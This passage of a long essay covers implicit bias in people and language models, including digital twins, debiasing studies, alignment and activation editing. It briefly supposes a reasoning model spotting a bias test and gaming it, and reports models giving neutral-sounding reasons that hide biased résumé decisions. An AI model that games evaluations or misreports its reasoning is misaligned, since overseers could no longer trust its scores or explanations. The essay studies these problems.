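The pantry's mistakes mainly affect its owner, but Nora's assistant also decides where other people can stay. If every host decided as she does, a guest from the favored group would have a 0.8 percent chance of three rejections in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while a guest from the other group would have a 6.4 percent chance, eight times as high. Nora's sincere belief in equality wouldn't lower that guest's chance of rejection, and neither would a philosophical proof that the bias isn't really hers.

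Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make a user's preferences the target in the first place. In outline:

1. People's preferences vary with context and change over time, so there is often no single set of them to match.
2. Some preferences are ones that nobody should help to satisfy.
3. An assistant should therefore meet the standards of a good assistant, and treat its user's preferences as information about how to help.
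4. A good assistant respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone and refuse a direct request to do so.

By this standard, the imitator is a bad assistant even if Nora, on reflection, wants what it does. The argument depends on how the standards are chosen, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate them. They warn against simply polling raters, because if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will cause harm. They suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect most, which here would mean asking the guests that hosts tend to turn away.

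A critic could reply that an assistant with standards of its own is no longer the user's. The objection has some force, since few people would want software to question whom they invite to dinner, even though a guest list can be as lopsided as Nora's bookings. Renting is different because strangers depend on it and Nora has offered the flat to the public. An assistant's standards should be stricter the more it controls access to things other people need.

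Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, offer a way to count the guests' interests. They point out that predictions about people often decide who gets something scarce, and propose judging a system by the welfare it produces:

welfare = average of (weight × benefit) over everyone affected

Suppose Nora's flat has room for 140 stays a year. The imitator would accept 80 own-group and 60 out-group guests, while a fair assistant might accept 70 of each. If every guest benefits equally and has the same weight, total welfare is the same in both cases. A developer would need to care about how the benefits are distributed, or why the guests lost their places, to prefer the second outcome, and the formula makes that judgment explicit without settling it.

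Lawmakers in many places have already made this decision. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1866 guarantees equal rights to make contracts regardless of race, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this applies to private parties. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that a person can discriminate unlawfully without being conscious of the reason for it. Under such a rule, Nora can't defend her decisions by saying she disavows the attitude behind them. The law varies with the country and the kind of rental, and it often exempts people who let rooms in their own homes. Where the law applies, it determines what the assistant may do with Nora's requests, regardless of which attitude is hers.

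The third assistant can show Nora the gap and ask what caused it, but it shouldn't offer to "continue as before" if that would be illegal.

### Can a model learn one person's reactions?

Nora's software has an unusual advantage, which is a record of the very decisions it will take over. Even so, it needs a lot of them. With n requests from each group and acceptance rates of 80 and 60 percent, the margin of error for the gap is

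1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n)

The margin falls below the 20-point gap only when n reaches 39, which would take Nora about five months. If her gap were 10 points (75 and 65 percent), she would need about 160 requests from each group, or more than a year and a half. Someone who hires one person a year will never produce enough data.

Most assistants would have to infer a user's reactions from other material, such as messages or posts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this for personality. Four models were given the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked to fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. For openness to experience, GPT-4's scores were off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population's scores. GPT-4 therefore seems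 to have learned something from the posts.

But when the researchers withheld the posts, GPT-4's error was still only 0.58, and two smaller models reached 0.47. The error also varied widely between people. GPT-4's was about 1.1 for the least open quarter, compared with 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The typical person in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everybody as fairly open will do well on average but badly for people who aren't. Giving the models more text didn't reliably help. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a low average error would still be weak evidence of individual fit.

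The same thing could happen with bias. Suppose 80 of 100 hosts have a gap of 2 points and the other 20 have a gap of 20 points. A model that predicts 2 points for everyone has an average error of only 3.6 points, but it is wrong about every host with a serious bias. A developer should report errors separately for people with small and large gaps, and check whether the model predicts a person's gap better with that person's data than without it.

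Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar problem in twins built from people's survey answers. The twins were 68 to 72 percent accurate across 17 tasks, but most correlations between their answers and those of the individuals they modeled were below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, the correlations were within the range expected from random answers. Correcting the twins' average error on each question of a personality test made the group averages match but hardly improved the correlations. A developer can match the average host this way without learning anything about Nora.

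The twins also reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 reasoning biases tested in the human sample, depending on the model. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45 percent of people typically refuse it, but the five models with reported figures refused it 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the time. If this carried over to reactions to social groups, a twin of Nora might treat guests more equally than she does. Her guests would benefit, but only because the twin had failed to imitate her, and the next model might imitate her better.

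Neither study measured implicit attitudes. Software can probably learn a pattern from one person's frequent, recorded decisions, but there is currently little reason to think it can infer her disavowed reactions from anything else. Even a clear pattern in those decisions could come from either an attitude toward a group or something else, such as a worry about a boiler.

### Can users tell whether an assistant represents them?

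An assistant that asks its users for guidance relies on them to judge whether it has understood them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. Twelve people in Britain helped build agents to represent their preferences about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. The person then corrected it in an interview, compared their own answers with the agent's, and had the description revised where the answers differed.

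Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Yet when people and their agents separately answered questions about new situations, their answers ranged from full agreement to almost none. The agents never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did, and they resembled one another more than the people did. On a proposal to slow down car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was in favor and the owner against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

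Fell thinks taking part made people trust their agents too much. They had watched their agent improve, felt they had helped to make it, and may have mistaken general statements for personal ones, as people do with horoscopes. With only 12 participants, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. People's views on unfamiliar topics also shift, so some of the mismatches may have occurred because the person changed their mind rather than because the agent made a mistake.

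Some participants moved toward their agent's view. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances, but after reading his agent's answer he decided that he objected only to control by other people. The agent may have helped him work out what he thought, or it may have persuaded him. As *Constructive Alignment* points out, a developer who looks only at user satisfaction can't tell whether a system respects users' wishes or has changed those wishes.

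An assistant that imitates Nora could influence her for the worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which working with a biased algorithm made people more biased, by as much as working with an accurate one made them more accurate. Yet people thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less. If Nora reads the assistant's suggestions every morning, her decisions may drift toward them, and the growing agreement would look like proof that the software knows her well.

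Fell's participants mostly wanted an agent that would advise them at first and act only with their permission. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect Nora if the advice changes her mind before she gives permission. She could answer a random tenth of her requests without seeing what the assistant suggests, and the assistant could compare its own acceptance rates with hers, both for those requests and for the rest. She would then find out whether the assistant still follows her rules and whether she still follows them herself.

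## Should debiasing change associations, stated views or decisions?

Frank's company has counted his shortlists and wants them to be fair. It could try to change his associations, so that a woman's name no longer makes him doubtful. It could try to change his stated views, though he already says that women and men are equally suited to engineering. Or it could try to change his decisions directly, for example by having a colleague check the applications he rejects. People call all three "debiasing", but success with one doesn't guarantee success with the others.

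The same is true of software. Suppose the company is choosing between three models to draw up shortlists. It has each one sort words, answer a questionnaire, and review equally strong applications from women and men:

| Model | Association of men with engineering (0 = none, 1 = complete) | Agrees that men make better engineers | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.7 | No | 50% | 50% |
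| B | 0 | No | 60% | 40% |
| C | 0 | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Model B does best on the first two tests, which are also the cheapest to run, but it is the only model that would put Elena at a disadvantage. Real models can also do well on one test and poorly on another. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 had the least bias about age on a standard question-answering test and the most on a word association test.

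### How long do changed associations last?

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine procedures that had lowered scores on the race IAT in earlier research. More than 6,300 non-Black students took part in two studies. They took the test right after the procedure and again some days later, on average 3.3 days in the first study and 1.9 in the second, which was much larger. The table shows how far each procedure lowered scores compared with no procedure, in standard deviations:

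| Procedure | Right away | After the delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Story with a White attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practice with admired Black people and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dodgeball game with Black teammates and unfair White opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 |
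| Survival story with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Argument for multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Responding when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Seeing Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

All nine procedures worked at first, but nearly all of the effect then disappeared. Only the plan to think "good" still had an effect whose interval excluded zero (0.01 to 0.24), and that effect missed the researchers' stricter threshold. Students who came back sooner retained no more of the change than those who came back later, so the effects probably faded within about a day.

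For comparison, Lai and colleagues included a sham procedure that told students to fake their scores by slowing down when Black faces shared a key with bad words and speeding up when White faces did. This lowered scores about twice as much as the best real procedure, presumably without changing anyone's associations. Five of the eight real procedures also told students what to think about during the test. Those five lowered scores by an average of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for the other three. Some of the immediate improvement may therefore have come from students following instructions.

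In the larger study, the scores of students who went through no procedure still dropped from 0.58 to 0.48 between their first and second tests, probably because they had become used to the task. A company that tested its staff before and after a course, without a comparison group, could easily credit the course with a drop like this.

These were single sessions lasting minutes, so they don't show that associations can't change. Years of working with women engineers might do more.

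### Do changed scores change behavior?

Even a lasting change in Frank's score wouldn't help Elena if he kept making the same choices. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with a total of 87,418 participants. Most of the studies were about relations between groups, but some covered topics such as health and phobias. Because the studies compared many different procedures, the researchers used network meta-analysis, which can estimate how procedure B compares with C by combining a study that compares A with B and another that compares A with C.

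Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and those that gave people a goal such as avoiding bias lowered them by 0.29. Self-reports generally changed less. The direct procedures changed behavior by only 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.20. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behavior by 0.39 but implicit scores by only 0.05, though just six of these procedures measured behavior.

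Forscher and colleagues then tested whether changes in implicit scores accounted for the changes in behavior. They found no sign of this, though only 63 samples had the necessary data.

A rough calculation shows how to read this null result. In these studies, implicit scores and behavior correlated at 0.09. Suppose that the whole correlation is causal, so that lowering someone's score changes their behavior in proportion. A procedure that lowers scores by 0.23 should then change behavior by

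0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

A researcher comparing two groups would need about 39,000 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. So the result doesn't show that associations have no influence on behavior, but it is good evidence against expecting much from short exercises that lower scores. The observed change of 0.10 is about five times the predicted size, so if it is real, most of it probably had another cause.

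Forscher and colleagues consider several explanations for the null result. Some studies measured behavior only loosely related to the association, such as donations to children in South African or Colombian slums. A procedure may also have changed something else that worked in the opposite direction. Implicit tests are noisy, and some procedures, such as telling people to fake their responses, change test scores without changing the association.

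Forscher and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that automatic associations are a "scar" left by things that people often encounter together, and have little effect of their own. In that case, changing Frank's associations would do little, and the company should instead change his surroundings or give him ways to resist their influence. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the results of experiments with newly formed attitudes, where changes in implicit and explicit attitudes seem to depend on each other. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

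Most of the studies also had the same limits as Lai's. Only 3 percent of the samples went through more than one session, and fewer than 7 percent were tested for longer-term effects. Results that weren't statistically significant were underrepresented, so the true effects on implicit scores may be smaller than the averages.

*Biased against Debiasing* (2017) argues that we are obliged to take steps to reduce our own biases "if we can". The condition matters because Frank can't change his associations much in an afternoon, but he can count his shortlists and reread the files he rejected. Schmader et al. distinguish changing associations from increasing motivation, raising awareness and changing norms, and argue that each goal needs a different intervention. A course that makes Frank aware of his record could be worthwhile even if his IAT score stayed the same.

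### When a model overlooks race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the part of post-training meant to bring a model's behavior into line with human values. Some prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver. Others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", in a version of the Word Association Test.

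| Response | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agrees with a statement linking "black" to something negative | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment made the model's statements much fairer and its word pairings much less fair. Sun and colleagues explain this by the double meaning of "black" and "white":

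1. Alignment teaches the model to avoid linking racial groups with bad things.
2. When a prompt is clearly about race, the model represents "black" as a race and avoids the link.
3. A bare list of words could be about race or color, and the aligned model represents "black" as a color.
4. Its training about race then has no effect, and it pairs "black" with guilt and weapons.

To test the third step, they copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's activations for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The aligned model's activations pushed the answer toward "color" as strongly as activations from prompts that mentioned color outright. Activations from the model before alignment didn't strongly favor either answer.

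If the model reads "black" as a color, however, its pairings may reveal little about how it treats Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model paired the negative words with the Black names only 38.5 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it makes the 91.4 percent figure weak evidence about hiring.

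### Making the model notice race

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adding the concept of race to a model's processing, whereas many debiasing methods try to remove a concept. In one experiment with the 8B model, they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The change worked best in the model's early layers and had little or no effect in later ones.

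In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. Biased pairings fell to 42.4 percent. Training only the early layers reduced biased pairings just as much, and it also cut the model's agreement with biased statements from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. Responses that failed to answer the question rose slightly, from 0.7 to 3.7 percent, compared with a rise to about 17 percent when the researchers trained all the layers.

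The experiments are good evidence that making a model represent race can reduce stereotyped output, but weaker evidence for the whole explanation. Nobody directly observed the safety training switching on or off. An 8B model agreed with 61.1 percent of the biased statements, so it didn't have the fair stated views that made the 70B model's pairings surprising. The training answers also went beyond explaining that "black" can mean a race. One described how companies enforce workplace policies unequally against Black and White employees, so the model may have learned to be careful about racial inequality in general.

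### Does reasoning make a model less biased?

Frank treats Elena more fairly when he has time to think. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, by Apsel and Jones, tests whether models are also fairer when they reason first. They ran the Word Association Test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Higher scores mean more stereotyped pairings.

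| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The drops for Claude and the GPT models were large, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The evidence from Claude is cleaner because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the gap between them.

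Reasoning might simply weaken all learned associations. To check, Apsel and Jones used eight verbs that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear with positive or negative words. People write about causing damage and restoring peace, so "cause" picks up a negative association and "restore" a positive one. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair such verbs with words that matched these associations. Reasoning made no significant difference, and the scores of Claude and the GPT models rose slightly. Eight verbs is a small sample, but a drop as large as Claude's on social stereotypes would probably have shown up.

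So reasoning seems to affect social stereotypes in particular. The model may consider whether a pairing is fair and decide against it, or it may recognize a sensitive test and give the answer that such tests reward. It could do the latter by alternating "Julia" and "Ben" down the list, which would give a score near zero without any thought about weddings or offices.

The results by topic fit both explanations. Reasoning had the largest effects on the well-known stereotypes linking race with guilt and gender with careers. It had almost no effect on skin tone and weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" also have everyday meanings unrelated to people. Whether a model was considering fairness or merely spotting a test, it would first have to recognize the stereotype. Recognition probably plays some part, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet often discussed bias, and sometimes named the IAT, when Lee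 and Lai gave it a similar task.

Recognition and judgment can go together. Frank rereads Elena's file because he realizes he may have been unfair. This is more than test-taking because nobody is testing him and rereading the file can get Elena an interview. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may just score lower on this particular test. A better experiment would compare hiring decisions with and without reasoning, using ordinary applications that don't mention bias.

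Some evidence already suggests that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to find bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models review résumés, sometimes asking them for a short explanation before the decision. When race or gender affected the decisions, the models still gave neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias.

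### Removing race and gender from a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks started from tests in which models looked fair as long as the prompt told them not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Despite the warnings against bias, the models then favored Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Removing names wouldn't necessarily have helped, because models also reacted to colleges that suggested a candidate's race.

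Better instructions might have worked in one setting and failed in the next, so the researchers changed the models' activations instead. They compared the average activations for two groups, such as men and women, to find a direction u that separates them. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint b along that direction:

new h = h + (b − h·u)u

Here h·u is the position of the activations h along the direction. If men average 3 and women average 1, the midpoint is 2, and the formula moves both Frank's and Elena's applications to 2. The rest of the activations stay the same, so the model can still use Elena's engineering experience.

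This reduced the differences to less than 2.5 percent in every test, and usually to less than 1 percent, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples.

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by making race less prominent. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the word-pairing task, the model had to recognize that "black" could refer to people before its training against racial stereotypes could help. In the hiring task, the model already recognized race, and the problem was that race affected its choices.

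A model that can't represent race may also fail to notice racism. To review Frank's rejections, a model would need to recognize Elena as a woman's name and know that managers often read a career gap as a lack of commitment in women but not in men. If developers had removed this knowledge, the model might accept Frank's reasons one by one and miss the pattern. Karvonen and Marks found only small losses on a general test of knowledge, but that test doesn't measure the ability to detect discrimination. The company could avoid this problem by editing the model only when it ranks applicants and checking the results with an unedited copy.

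A model's internal representations are still worth examining even if its decisions look fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that demographic details can change how a model internally represents someone's expertise when tests of its behavior detect no difference. Altering these representations changed hiring rates. Such a hidden difference could start to affect decisions when a new employer adds an instruction, much as bias appeared in the more realistic résumé tests.

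### What changing statements can hide

Developers have good reason to prevent models from making biased statements, even when those statements don't affect decisions. A tutoring program that told a girl she was unlikely to understand physics would harm her even if it graded her work fairly.

But fair statements are poor evidence of fair associations or decisions. In the larger of Lai's studies, students who said that avoiding prejudice was personally important to them reported weaker preferences for White people (a correlation of −0.30), though their IAT scores were only slightly lower than other students' (correlations of −0.05 to −0.10).

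Changing a model's stated views can also make its bias harder to detect. Before alignment, Llama agreed with about half of the biased statements, so an auditor could have found its bias by asking. After alignment, the same questions would have revealed little bias, although Llama's word pairings had become more stereotyped.

### Fair decisions need a standard

Decisions are what applicants live with, but to correct them the company has to say what a fair set of decisions would be. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, 60 people in each group are qualified, and there are 60 interviews, all for qualified applicants:

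| Standard | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same rate for all applicants (20%) | 40 | 20 |
| Same rate for qualified applicants (50%) | 30 | 30 |

Under the first standard, a qualified man has a 67 percent chance of an interview and a qualified woman has a 33 percent chance. Under the second, qualified men and women have equal chances, but 30 percent of the women who apply get an interview, compared with 15 percent of the men. No choice of 60 people can satisfy both standards, because a larger share of the women are qualified.

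The company could instead require that a decision stay the same when only the name changes. This would catch Frank's hesitation over Elena, but not a rule that rejects everyone with a career gap, even if far more women than men have gaps from caring for children.

The choice of standard also determines which models need correcting. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favor female and Black candidates and penalize disabled ones, and that alignment strengthens these effects. An employer who wants identical applications to get identical decisions would correct all three. An employer who thinks it is fair to compensate for discrimination elsewhere might keep the preferences for female and Black candidates. The penalty for disability is hard to defend on either view. Even identical treatment may not be enough for a candidate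 whose illness interrupted her career.

### When the endorsed view is prejudiced

It is tempting to avoid this choice by matching each manager's considered view. Frank endorses equal treatment, so debiasing would mean helping him to act on it. But the rule has a different result for Victor, who opposes women in engineering but keeps shortlisting them:

1. Debiasing should bring a person's decisions into line with what he endorses on reflection.
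2. On reflection, Victor endorses rejecting women.
3. So debiasing Victor should make him reject women.

Nobody would call the result debiasing. The second premise only describes Victor, so the first must be wrong. Huckleberry Finn believed he should turn Jim in, so a program that followed the same rule would have had him do it.

The same problem arises with real people. The students in Lai's studies openly reported a preference for White people, about half a standard deviation from neutral on average, and none of the nine procedures reliably changed it. Some may have regretted this preference, but a developer who treated such answers as the unbiased target would build it into the model. Correcting a recommender's ranking toward what users say they want has the same weakness if users say they want to see less of another group.

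A defender of the rule could answer that Victor would change his mind if he were better informed. Showing him the evidence might help, but he could know all the facts about women's work and still believe that their place is at home. If the defender insists that nobody could believe this after proper reflection, the defender is relying on a judgment about how to treat women to decide which reflection counts as proper.

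Replacing Victor's view with the majority's would help only where the majority is fair. In Huck's town, most people endorsed slavery.

The company can still use the views a manager endorses to work out what kind of help he needs, since Frank may welcome a reminder that Victor would ignore. But Elena's claim to a fair hearing doesn't depend on which of them opens her application. The company has to choose a standard it could defend to her as well as to its managers.
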